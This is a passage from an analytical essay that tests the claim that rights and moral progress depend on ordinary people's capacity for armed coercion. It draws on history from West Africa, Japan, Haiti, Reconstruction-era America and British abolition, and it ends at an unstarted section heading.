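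Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, dropped the assumption and allowed for coups by the rich. Their main example is Argentina, where votes for all men took effect in 1912. Coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and Argentines restored it in 1946, 1973 and 1983. Britain extended the vote several times over roughly the same hundred years without reversing an extension.

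They attribute the difference to inequality. Poor voters in a very unequal country want high taxes, which give the rich a reason to risk a coup. The voters would like to prevent one by promising to keep taxes low, but the rich do not believe them, because the voters can raise taxes again once the danger has passed. The poor now have the same commitment problem that their rulers had before. Recessions make a coup more likely, since there is less to lose from turmoil when the economy is already doing badly.

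In this theory, the ability to revolt helps the poor win the vote but does little to help them keep it. The model rules out a revolt immediately after a coup. Democracy lasts when the rich can tolerate what voters choose. Land reform and better schools can help, because voters tax less when wealth is more equal. But the rich may see a reform coming and stage a coup before it happens, as Acemoglu and Robinson think they did in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

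Ingesson and colleagues found no support for the idea that an army of conscripts protects an elected government. Conscripts might be expected to refuse to overthrow people they had voted for, but Argentina's army was full of conscripts during all three of its coups. Whatever power conscripts have over their government, they do not seem to use it reliably to defend democracy when their officers order them into the streets.

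A democracy may survive for other reasons after the threat has gone. von Knebel cites research showing that transitions to democracy were less likely to be reversed when the elite cooperated with the opposition. He also cites an estimate by Acemoglu and others that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent, which would give even some of the rich a reason to keep it.

### After the mass army

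The decades since about 1970 are a rough test, because many democracies came to need far fewer soldiers. Konstantinidis notes that Britain and the United States returned to professional armies after each world war once the danger had passed, while France, Italy and Spain gave up conscription only after the Cold War. Britain ended conscription for good in the early 1960s, and the United States did in 1973. The American armed forces had about 12 million members in 1945, more than 8 per cent of the population, and now have about 1.3 million on active duty, roughly 0.4 per cent.

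Onorato and colleagues attribute the decline partly to precise long-range weapons, which made huge armies less useful. They are more cautious about this than about railways. They found that countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer people, but they had no good way to rule out that countries sought missiles because they already wanted smaller armies.

In the countries that gave up conscription first, people did not begin to lose the vote. Some should have if they had kept it only because their rulers needed soldiers. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam and campaigners were saying that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Ending the draft two years later removed the best argument for the change, but eighteen-year-olds kept the vote.

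Democracy also spread. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted about 30 countries that became democratic between 1974 and 1990, roughly doubling the number of democracies. Other rights grew too, often for people with no military leverage. English judges ruled in 1991 that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife, and the Netherlands allowed same-sex couples to marry in 2001. If the strong version of the coercion claim were true, democracy and rights should have stagnated or declined in these decades.

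A defender can object that the test is not very clean. Many of the countries that became democratic after 1974 still had conscript armies, and in Portugal army officers tired of a colonial war overthrew the dictatorship. Governments that no longer needed millions of soldiers still needed police, taxpayers and workers, any of whom could cause trouble. These are fair points, but a defender who makes them concedes that the mass army was not necessary for keeping the vote, and that people's remaining leverage came largely from work, money and cooperation, much of which does not count as coercive means.

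Those who think that rights depend on soldiers could also reply that the decline in democracy was only delayed, and is a late result of changes that began around 1970. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that measures democracy, counted 45 in 2024. Von Knebel also cites a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline has begun.

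The pattern does not fit that explanation well. Some forty years passed between the shrinking of the great powers' armies and the worst of the decline in democracy, and democracy made some of its largest gains ever in between. The decline also hasn't followed the end of conscription across countries. Hungary abolished conscription in 2004 and became much less democratic after 2010. But democracy declined just as badly in Turkey, which had a large conscript army, and in India, which has relied on volunteers since independence. In all three countries, elected leaders put pressure on courts, journalists and opponents while nearly every adult kept the right to vote.

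## Guns in slavery, conquest and liberation

Places where guns arrived suddenly and in large numbers should offer some of the clearest evidence on whether people are treated better when ordinary people have weapons. European traders shipped millions of guns to West Africa in the eighteenth century and also armed many Native nations in North America. In both places, some buyers used their guns to capture and sell their neighbours.

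### Guns for captives in West Africa

European merchants on the West African coast paid for captives with cloth, iron, rum, cowrie shells and, increasingly, guns. The Catholic Church had forbidden the sale of firearms to non-Christians, but Dutch and English Protestants ignored the ban, and the Portuguese soon copied them. In the early 1680s England's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 guns a year. Richards (1980) tentatively estimated in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century* that by 1730 European traders together were landing 180,000 a year on the Gold and Slave Coasts, roughly modern Ghana, Togo and Benin.

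The price of a gun, measured in people, fell steeply. In 1682 a Dutch trader could buy a man for two muskets. After 1700, recorded rates include 24 to 32 guns for one captive, though these may have been cheaper guns. A ruler could now equip a large army by selling prisoners, and Richards thinks these prices enabled big militarized states to grow up along the coast.

The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described the result in 1974 as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting aggressively, although all would be better off if none did. A people without guns was easy to raid. To buy guns it needed something to sell, and Europeans wanted captives most. Even a people with no wish to raid its neighbours therefore had a reason to do so.

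Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested this idea with annual British records from 1699 to 1807. He tracked gunpowder because the customs records don't list guns separately, and because powder soon spoils in a damp climate, so imports are a fair guide to how much was used. Gunpowder imports and slave exports rose together, as many unrelated things do over a century, so Whatley checked whether more captives left Africa in the year after powder imports were above their normal level.

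Whatley found that when gunpowder was 10 per cent above normal, slave exports rose by about 1.5 per cent in the following year. Higher slave exports then attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years, which completed the cycle. Whatley writes that a 1 per cent increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by 50 per cent on average over five years, but he almost certainly means 0.5 per cent, since his simpler regressions give five-year effects of 0.36 and 0.40 per cent. On that reading, doubling gunpowder would have raised slave exports by about 40 per cent.

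The evidence is weaker than Whatley's conclusions suggest. If gunpowder had no effect, he would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting a result this strong. Before he adjusted for ports where British traders faced competition, the equivalent figure was about 20 per cent. He also repeated the analysis for 17 other classes of goods. Wrought iron, which may include guns, gave a similar result, but glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one class of textiles also passed the statistical test. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so some of the apparent effect of gunpowder may come from trade in general.

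Whatley used the British government's gunpowder purchases to separate cause from coincidence. When a European war ended, powder mills had spare capacity and sold their output cheaply to the African trade, for reasons unrelated to African politics. This method also gave a positive effect, but spare capacity was a weak predictor of powder exports, and peace also made the sea safer for slave ships. An earlier version of the paper, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (Whatley 2014), placed the cycle in the first half of the eighteenth century, so its timing seems to depend on the statistical model.

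Many historians think this idea is too simple. John Thornton argued that African states fought for their own reasons and bought guns because their armies were growing. *Doing Honor to African History* (2024), a blog essay on his work, recounts his evidence that African armies before 1680 fought mainly with spears and swords, and that European attempts to conquer the mainland nearly always failed. But that evidence comes from before most of the guns arrived. David Northrup thought that people inland from the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, used their guns mostly for hunting, self-defence and funeral salutes. Against this, Whatley cites later research on the Aro, a trading network that used force to push into the densely populated interior at about the time slave exports rose.

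Even if Thornton is right about what caused the wars, West Africa fits the coercion claim poorly. Guns became cheap and plentiful, and more people lost their freedom. Some villagers bought guns to defend themselves, but they often had to sell other people to get them.

### More guns and more equal guns

The number of guns can grow without making force more equal. Suppose two neighbouring kingdoms have 1,000 adults each, and each king keeps 10 guns for his guards. If one king buys 90 more, the kingdoms become less equal in strength. If the other king then buys 90 as well, the kingdoms are evenly matched again, but farmers in both are weaker relative to their king than they were at the start, because each king can now arm 100 guards. Force becomes more equal within a kingdom only when the farmers get guns of their own.

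The coercion claim is about this last change, and West Africa mostly experienced the others. The number of guns rose enormously. Coastal states gained an advantage over their inland neighbours, and the kingdom of Asante, in modern Ghana, kept its advantage by forbidding anyone to send arms north. Its eastern neighbour Dahomey built a large standing army of musketeers, which made its king stronger at home as well as abroad.

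The same distinction helps explain why Hariri and Wingender found that modern weapons helped autocrats survive. Imported arms brought poorer countries closer to the great powers in strength, but also gave rulers an advantage over their own people.

### Deadlier weapons and prosperity

Deadlier weapons can make life safer or more dangerous, even when both sides have the same ones. *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies*, a 2026 working paper by Samuel Lee and two co-authors, presents a model in which the outcome depends on how much people have to lose and on whether the weapon favours the attacker.

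In a simplified example, a farmer is deciding whether to attack his neighbour over something worth between 0 and 40 sacks of grain, with every value equally likely. An attack wins it for his household even if he dies. He expects to earn 120 sacks in the rest of his life. If they fight with clubs, each man has a 10 per cent chance of being killed, so the farmer loses an average of 12 sacks of future earnings by attacking. He attacks only if the prize is worth more than that, which is true 70 per cent of the time, so each man's risk of death per quarrel is 7 per cent. With swords, the chance of being killed in a fight rises to 30 per cent and the average loss to 36 sacks. He then attacks only 10 per cent of the time, so the risk per quarrel falls to 3 per cent.

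Now suppose the farmers are poor and expect to earn only 20 more sacks. Swords raise an attacker's expected loss from 2 sacks to 6, which deters hardly anyone. The farmers fight in 85 per cent of quarrels instead of 95 per cent, and the risk of death per quarrel rises from 9.5 per cent to 25.5 per cent.

In the model, these effects build on themselves. People who expect to live long invest more in their farms, so they have more to lose and fight less. People who expect to die young invest little, so they have less and less to lose by fighting. Lee and his co-authors call the poor society's cycle a "desperation trap", which deadlier weapons make worse.

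A weapon that favours surprise can have the same effect in a rich society. If the prosperous farmer has a gun and can shoot first, he may run only a 5 per cent risk while his neighbour runs a 30 per cent risk. He then loses 6 sacks on average by attacking, as little as the poor farmer with a sword. City Journal's *When Do Weapons Make Things Worse?* (2026) describes another feature of the model, a weapon's capacity to hit several targets, which reduces the advantage of numbers. This matters for the coercion claim because numbers are usually ordinary people's main advantage over their rulers.

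One of the paper's examples is medieval Iceland, where farming households kept order from 930 to 1262 without a king. They settled disputes in assemblies and threatened blood feud against anyone who attacked them. They had farms to lose, and swords and shields gave a defender a good chance of hitting back. Deterrence can explain peace between people who are able to retaliate, but it doesn't protect those who can't, and Icelanders kept slaves for part of this period.

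As City Journal says, the paper relies on theory and a few debatable histories, and is not hard proof of much. A model with several conditions can also fit most cases after the fact. The paper's predictions about gun violence in poor American neighbourhoods would be a better test, because researchers could measure incomes and weapons there before looking at deaths.

### Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making large numbers of them for the armies in the country's civil wars. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was close to winning those wars, ordered his officials to collect weapons from the peasants. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled from 1603 to 1868. Under them, the hereditary warriors called samurai had the right to wear two swords, and the law kept farmers, artisans and merchants below them. Apart from a large rebellion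 in 1637–38, the country had more than two centuries of internal peace.

Lee argues that Japan could absorb firearms because it was growing richer and its institutions controlled the weapons. That seems plausible, but it explains peace and growth, not rights. Commoners were much safer than during the civil wars but still had no say in who ruled them. If lasting safety from war counts as moral progress, Japan achieved some by concentrating force, the opposite of what the strong version predicts.

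Historians such as David Howell have shown that villagers in Tokugawa Japan kept many firearms, usually with official permission, to drive boar and deer away from their crops. The popular story that Japan gave up guns is therefore also mistaken. Peasants protested thousands of times during the Tokugawa period but very rarely shot at officials. Lords often reduced taxes after a protest and then executed its leaders. Villagers with guns could therefore win a concession without gaining any right to future ones.

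The end of the period fits the coercion claim better. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the government that replaced the shogun in 1868 wanted an army that could face Western powers. It began conscripting commoners in 1873 and abolished most of the samurai's privileges within a few years. Andreski would have expected a state to reduce differences of rank when it needed more soldiers. But the conscripts had to wait a long time for political power, since only about 1 per cent of the population could vote in Japan's first national election in 1890.

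### Native American nations

In North America, the nations that got guns first often attacked those that had none. The historian David Silverman, whose book *Thundersticks* is the subject of *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* (Holden, 2016), names the Iroquois, the Comanches, the Blackfeet and the slave-raiding peoples of the Southeast among those that gained power this way. Their neighbours lost land, horses and people, and then tried to get guns themselves. Alan Gallay estimates that English colonists in the Southeast bought and sold between 24,000 and 51,000 Native captives from 1670 to 1715.

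Armed Native American nations won concessions from the colonists. They played English, French, Dutch and Spanish suppliers off against one another and threatened to take their furs elsewhere. Colonial governments feared the cost of fighting them, so they regularly gave powerful nations gunpowder and free gun repairs as part of diplomacy. This is good evidence that people who can do harm get better terms. Those terms lasted only while the colonists had something to fear. By 1890, roughly a quarter of a million of the United States' about 63 million people were Native American.

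Silverman argues that a shortage of guns does not explain the final defeat. Most nations remained well armed until they lost their independence, and some had better weapons than the soldiers they faced, but equal weapons were little help to a people outnumbered by hundreds to one.

The Comanches were armed but lost their power for other reasons. Mounted raiders with guns attacked scattered Mexican settlements that had little chance to retaliate. Lee and his co-authors write that the Comanche population tripled over a century, but that the raiders eventually ruined themselves by impoverishing the region they depended on. The historian Pekka Hämäläinen gives more weight to drought and the collapse of the bison herds in the 1840s and 1850s, which would have hurt the Comanches even if they had raided less.

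In Florida, guns protected people from slavery. The Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016), a review of Silverman's book, describes how the Seminoles bought weapons from Cuban and British traders and supplied them to villages of Black Seminoles, many of whom had escaped from plantations. Together they kept slave catchers out. In 1838, during a costly war against both groups, the American general Thomas Jesup promised freedom to Black Seminoles who surrendered and moved west. Ten years later, when the Black Seminoles were no longer a military threat in Florida, the US attorney general ruled that the promise had no legal force, and many of them fled to Mexico.

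### Colonial conquest

Europeans ruled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914. The machine gun was part of the reason. Hiram Maxim's version, invented in 1884, fired about 600 rounds a minute. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with Maxims, artillery and modern rifles killed about 11,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost 48 men. The victors were so much stronger that they had little reason to bargain.

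Weapons only partly explain the European conquest of Africa. Quinine reduced deaths from malaria, and steamboats carried troops and supplies inland. Europeans also did not do most of the fighting. At Omdurman, about two-thirds of the soldiers in the victorious British-led army were Egyptian or Sudanese. Machine guns reduced the number of soldiers a conqueror needed, but he still needed some who would serve him.

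African rulers made different choices about guns, and a 2018 review of Giacomo Macola's *The Gun in Central Africa* describes three. The Lozi, in modern Zambia, used guns to restore their monarchy. Msiri, a warlord in what is now southern Congo, used them to capture slaves and collect ivory until his own subjects rebelled. The Ngoni preferred the spear, for reasons of honour, and lost badly to colonial armies. Macola takes this variety as evidence against technological determinism, though the Ngoni could choose their weapons only until an enemy arrived with guns.

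Ethiopia is the clearest case of a country that bought enough guns in time to resist conquest. Its emperor, Menelik II, imported many rifles and artillery pieces, and in 1896 his army of around 100,000 destroyed an Italian invading force at Adwa. Ethiopia remained independent for another forty years. The guns that made Ethiopia more equal to Italy also gave Menelik's soldiers more power over the peoples to the south, whom they conquered during the same period. The soldiers settled among southern farmers as *neftenya*, or "gun-bearers", and lived off their labour, while slave traders prospered in the conquered lands. Ethiopia did not finally abolish slavery until 1942.

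The strong version cannot easily explain why colonial governments, which had more control over weapons than any previous ruler, ended most large-scale slave raiding in Africa. In 1890 European powers agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of modern firearms across much of the continent, partly to stop the raids, though the restriction also suited them as conquerors. In Northern Nigeria the British ended the raids but let slavery itself die out over more than thirty years. King Leopold II of Belgium justified his private colony, the Congo Free State, as a way to fight slavery, while its soldiers forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning houses and killing. Concentrated force reduced slave raiding in both places, but in Congo it also made forced labour and killing possible on an enormous scale.

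### The Haitian Revolution

The best example supporting the coercion claim is the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. In 1791 it had about half a million enslaved people, nearly nine-tenths of its population. They revolted that August with machetes, torches and whatever guns they could capture, and many later got weapons from Spain, which was soon at war with France.

Force is supposed to win rights in two ways, and both operated here. The revolt had made the plantations ungovernable, and the French commissioner Léger-Félicité Sonthonax needed soldiers against Spain, Britain and rebellious white colonists. In June 1793 he offered freedom to slaves who would fight for the French Republic, and in August he abolished slavery in the northern province. The government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in February 1794. Toussaint Louverture, the ablest rebel commander, then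 left the Spanish side for the French. C. L. R. James writes in *The Black Jacobins* that Louverture would hold up a gun in front of his troops and tell them it was their liberty.

The next ten years gave them reason to believe him. In 1802 Napoleon sent armies to Saint-Domingue and Guadeloupe to recover full control of France's Caribbean colonies. In Guadeloupe the French defeated the Black soldiers who resisted and within months restored slavery, which lasted there until 1848. When the news reached Saint-Domingue, where the French were confiscating guns, Black officers who had gone over to the French changed sides again. They beat the invaders with the help of yellow fever and declared independence in 1804, and slavery never returned.

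Comparing Saint-Domingue with Guadeloupe is about as close to an experiment as this history offers. Both colonies had been under the same abolition law, and the same ruler in Paris wanted to reverse it. Moral conviction was not obviously stronger in Saint-Domingue, since Louis Delgrès and hundreds of his followers in Guadeloupe blew themselves up rather than return to slavery. But Saint-Domingue had far more people, a much larger army and more experienced commanders. Disease also killed most of the French soldiers sent there, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of weapons alone. It still suggests that former slaves needed the means to fight to stay free.

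Armed force did not make Haitians equal to one another. In 1800 Louverture ordered field workers to stay on the plantations under military discipline, because he needed export crops to pay for his army, and later rulers imposed similar rules. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs in compensation for the former colonists. Haitians had defeated an army on land but had no navy that could break a blockade, and Haiti agreed to pay.

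### Black soldiers and the American vote

Abraham Lincoln first fought the American Civil War to preserve the Union, not to abolish slavery. By the summer of 1862 the Union was short of soldiers, and thousands of enslaved people had already escaped to its camps. The Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 declared slaves in rebel territory free and opened the army to Black men. About 179,000 Black men served, roughly a tenth of all Union soldiers, and most had been slaves.

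In a public letter that August, Lincoln wrote that Black men would not risk their lives for nothing, so the Union had promised them freedom, "and the promise being made, must be kept." A year later, when some politicians wanted him to drop emancipation in return for peace, he said privately that without Black troops he would have to abandon the war within three weeks. This supports the weak version, though the shortage of soldiers was not the only cause of emancipation. Lincoln had long thought slavery wrong, and Southern states had seceded because they feared that an antislavery party would restrict it.

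Military service also seems to have changed what people believed. In January 1865 the Confederacy was so short of men that its leaders were considering arming slaves. Howell Cobb, a Confederate general, objected that "if slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong." The Confederate Congress authorized their enlistment anyway, a few weeks before the end of the war. Cobb's remark suggests that armed service can change beliefs by giving people evidence against a theory they had used to justify slavery.

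In his last public speech, in April 1865, Lincoln said he would like educated Black men and those who had fought for the Union to have the vote. Congress went much further in 1867, when it put ten Southern states under military rule and required them to let Black men vote, a right that depended there on the occupying army. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial restrictions on the vote throughout the country. Gratitude to soldiers helped, but Republicans also needed Black votes to hold the South. In 1867, after many Black men had served, white voters in Ohio, Minnesota and Kansas still refused them the vote.

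### The end of Reconstruction

White Southerners began almost at once to use force to take the vote away from Black men. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, a white force with rifles and a small cannon attacked Black men who were defending the courthouse and killed at least 60 of them, many after they had surrendered. Three of the attackers died. Federal prosecutors won three convictions, but the Supreme Court threw them out in 1876, partly because it held that the Bill of Rights did not protect citizens from one another. In Mississippi in 1875, armed white groups attacked Republican meetings and kept Black voters from the polls. Yazoo County, which had a large Black majority, recorded seven Republican votes. The governor asked for federal troops, but President Ulysses Grant's administration refused to send them.

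In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers protecting the last two Republican state governments in the South. Black men kept voting in many places through the 1880s, though fraud and violence made it harder. Starting in 1890, Southern states passed laws that kept nearly all of them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, white supremacists with a machine gun on a wagon killed Black residents and forced the elected city government to resign.

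Black Southerners owned guns. In 1892 the journalist Ida B. Wells wrote that "a Winchester rifle should have a place of honor in every black home", and she gave two recent examples of armed men who had prevented a lynching. But Black Southerners usually faced opponents who were better armed and better organized, many of them former Confederate officers and cavalrymen. They lost even in Mississippi and South Carolina, where they were a majority. A household rifle might stop a small mob, but it could not protect a polling station from several hundred organized men whom no court would punish.

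These events are strong evidence for the moderate version's claim that the vote depended on force. But the federal government could have sent more troops at any time. It had defeated the whole Confederacy ten years earlier, and the white groups in Mississippi were far weaker. The balance of weapons in the South shifted because Northern opinion had changed. The government held back because Northern voters were tired of the conflict, worried about an economic depression and often unwilling to see Black people as equals.

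Emancipation lasted even after most of the people freed by the Thirteenth Amendment could no longer vote, rely on the courts or defend themselves against the armed groups that governed their counties. Nobody could legally sell a child away from its mother again, although Southern states leased convicts to private employers, often after arresting Black men on trivial charges, and debt tied many farm workers to their landlords.

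## Moral change with other causes

Black Southerners kept their legal freedom after they had lost the means to defend it, so something besides force helped preserve it. The third premise of the coercion claim is that most moral progress consists of concessions won by leverage, so a defender of the claim has to treat such cases as exceptions. The main rival explanations are campaigning, the economic value of free people, and a growing sense of safety. The hardest cases for the claim are gains for those who had few weapons or none, including most women, young children and animals.

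### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the usual example of a country putting conscience above self-interest. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the Africans taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade anyway in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Britain also spent decades trying to make other countries end the trade.

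Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mainly of disease, and that the country gave up an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of theirs in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

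Most of that cost was lost business rather than money spent. Patrols, courts and diplomacy took 0.05 per cent of national income a year and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 per cent, while the lost slave trade accounts for 0.55 per cent and lost exports to the West Indies for 0.54. Lost business is hard to measure, since nobody knows how much British merchants would have sold if the trade had stayed legal. The eight items in the estimate add up to 1.95 per cent, which is 0.17 more than the total given. Lost exports to West Africa are also put at 0.17, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left them out of the total to avoid counting the same sales twice. But even a third of their total would be more than twice what those modern donors gave.

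Many supporters of abolition expected it to cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they thought ending it would reduce their exports to Africa. The £20 million that Parliament paid slave owners in compensation shocked a country already worried about debt and taxes.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute this mainly to Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The Dissenters saw ending slavery as part of saving England. Many believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and they took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of a single corrupt system that oppressed them too. Kaufmann and Pape don't think universal benevolence explains it, because most Britons had disapproved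 of slavery since the mid-eighteenth century and done nothing about it.

The campaigners for abolition were very good at organizing. They collected about 390,000 signatures in 1791–92 and nearly 1.5 million in 1833, almost twice the number of voters. Dissenters made up about 6 per cent of adults by the mid-1830s, but around 21 per cent of the electorate after the Reform Act of 1832. Since elections were close, both parties needed their votes. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting deals "saintly logrolls", in which politicians with other priorities voted for abolition to gain support or respectability.

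A defender of the coercion claim can point out that fear played a part in this history. Some Tories accepted abolition in 1807 because it was the least threatening reform on offer and might reduce the pressure for others. Fear of revolution also helped to pass the Reform Act, which gave many Dissenters the vote. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, found that members of Parliament were more likely to vote against slavery when there was labour unrest at home, which suggests that some of them used a popular cause to distract from domestic grievances.

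That explains why Parliament wanted to concede something, but not why it chose to help people across an ocean. Fear could also hinder abolition. Between 1793 and 1805, when the French Revolution frightened British conservatives most, they turned against reform in general, and abolition bills repeatedly failed.

Force mattered more once Britain turned to other countries' slave trade. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the navy used over 14 per cent of its fleet on anti-slavery patrols at the peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, yet the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. In 1850 Britain sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships, and Brazil banned the trade that September. A Boston Review account of Jenny Martinez's work on the slave trade gives more credit to conviction, treaties and courts. Either way, the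 weapons belonged to the strongest navy in the world and had not spread to anyone else. Campaigners in Britain determined what the navy used them for.

### What the enslaved did themselves

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks that crediting abolition to British conscience leaves out the slaves themselves. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that moral argument by itself did little to persuade slaveholders, who wrote many volumes claiming that slaves were happier than factory workers in the North. The best evidence against this claim was that slaves kept escaping to the North, while few, if any, free workers went south to become slaves.

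Even opponents of slavery reasoned badly when they reasoned alone. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but thought most slaves should wait decades for their freedom so that their owners would not face ruin. Anderson argues that powerful people have biases they cannot correct by thinking alone. They need others to criticize them in ways that make it difficult to carry on as usual. She calls this "contention", which includes petitions, boycotts and strikes, as well as running away, breaking tools and roasting the master's pig.

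Anderson's argument and the coercion claim share the idea that the powerful rarely listen while they can act with impunity. But most of what Anderson describes involves no weapons, and it changes minds partly by giving people evidence. A slave who runs away shows that he rejects his enslavement, whether or not anyone fears him.

The Jamaican revolt of 1831–32 began as contention of this kind. At Christmas, tens of thousands of enslaved workers led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, stopped work and demanded wages. Within days they were burning plantations. They had few guns, and soldiers and militia defeated them within weeks. Fourteen white people died. The authorities killed about 200 rebels in the fighting and executed more than 300 afterwards. Parliament passed the Emancipation Act in August 1833.

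The revolt could have influenced Parliament through fear or sympathy. The abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton appealed to both in 1832, when he told the Commons that slavery would end in a colonial civil war in which the English people and Heaven would side with the slaves. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan 2024), an unfinished draft, provides some evidence for fear. It finds that English and Welsh members were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where there had been revolts. People everywhere could read about the revolts in newspapers, so the additional effect in constituencies with more of these owners suggests that some owners preferred compensation to the risk of losing an estate.

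Haigh (2020) studied the other route. Planters falsely accused Baptist missionaries of starting the failed revolt, and planter-led militias burned their chapels. News of this brought many British evangelicals into anti-slavery politics. An earlier Jamaican revolt, Tacky's Rebellion of 1760, also failed but had a similar effect. In *Slavery and the Enlightenment in Jamaica and the British Empire, 1760–1772*, Burnard argues that the horrific punishment of the rebels convinced some Britons that the planters were especially vicious.

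That could happen only because an audience was willing to care and able to vote. After a bloody revolt in Cuba in 1844, the Spanish authorities persecuted free Black people and then banned searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. Cuba's slaves had no group in Madrid equivalent to Britain's Dissenters. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits both persistent British activists and resistance by the enslaved. The Jamaican case supports that, since the campaign for emancipation had failed in Parliament in 1823 and the rebels were defeated militarily.

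Anderson compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), so critics are a little unfair when they complain that she draws a general law from very few cases. But all three were Atlantic plantation societies in the same period, and they influenced each other, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. A more serious problem is that people have passed laws to protect infants and animals, who did not campaign for them, so a group's own resistance can't be the only reason its treatment improves. Anderson can answer that allies may contend on a group's behalf, but then resistance from below is no longer essential.

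### Whether abolition had to happen

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that slavery could easily have remained legal today. He drew on the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. According to 80,000 Hours' notes to an interview with Brown, he argues that many civilizations had slaves, and some people in them questioned slavery, but a lasting and successful campaign to abolish it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, other societies should have produced similar campaigns.

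Brown has also studied the gap between disapproving of something and acting against it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he discusses people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified by it and did nothing. Whether such feelings turn into a movement may depend on chance events, such as a lost war that makes a religious minority fear for the nation.

The rarity of such movements is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the British had begun to suppress slavery around the world, later movements had less to do, so nobody can know whether one would otherwise have appeared in 1880 or 1920. The slaves of Saint-Domingue had also ended slavery there by revolt, four decades before Britain freed its own slaves. Still, if abolition depended on a few thousand Quakers and their allies, the spread of weapons cannot have been its main cause, because guns were common in many places that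 never had abolitionists.

### What free workers are worth

According to the economic explanation, rulers grant rights because free people produce more. Slaves have little reason to work well or suggest improvements, and an advanced economy needs workers who can read, move to better jobs and trust that nobody will seize their savings. States that grant these freedoms grow richer and defeat or outlast those that don't.

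The usual reply is that a slave in a mine can also be productive, but this holds less well for work that requires care. Suppose a slave digs ore worth 100, and his owner spends 20 on food and 20 on guards, leaving a profit of 60. A free miner would dig ore worth 120 but want 70 in wages, leaving 50, so the owner is better off with a slave even though a free man produces more. Now suppose they make clocks. A slave has no reason to take care, so his clocks are worth only 60, which leaves 20 after the same expenses. A free man's clocks are worth 150, which leaves 80 after the same wages, so this owner would make more by freeing his slave and paying him.

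The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea made a similar distinction in 1984. He argued that pain can make people work harder but also makes them anxious and resentful, so it suits digging and cutting cane better than work that needs care. Coercion and economics can also combine, as in the mining example. If the miners get weapons and the cost of guarding each one rises from 20 to 35, the owner's profit falls to 45, and even he would prefer free workers.

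Kaufmann and Pape regard as discredited the theory, put forward by the historian Eric Williams in 1944, that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. They report that British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after Britain abolished the slave trade, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Skilled workers can be forced to work too. Andrei Tupolev designed one of the Soviet Union's best wartime bombers while a prisoner in a design bureau run by the secret police.

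Industry may have mattered less directly. Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade and found that industrializing parishes sent more of them. In 1833 members of Parliament with manufacturing interests voted against slavery more often than other members. They apparently did not expect to profit from abolition, but only one of them had links to a plantation, compared with 30 per cent of members with merchant interests. The manufacturing members also used more universalist language, about harm and fairness, even in speeches on other subjects. Few of the aristocrats had plantations either, about 7 per cent, but they tended to talk and vote the other way. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialization gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and already disliked slavery.

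In this theory, the manufacturers' leverage came from money, which can spread power without spreading weapons. The economic explanation accounts for political rights less well, because employers who need literate workers don't obviously need them to vote. Modern China, for example, has educated hundreds of millions of people and grown much richer under one party.

### Safety and threat

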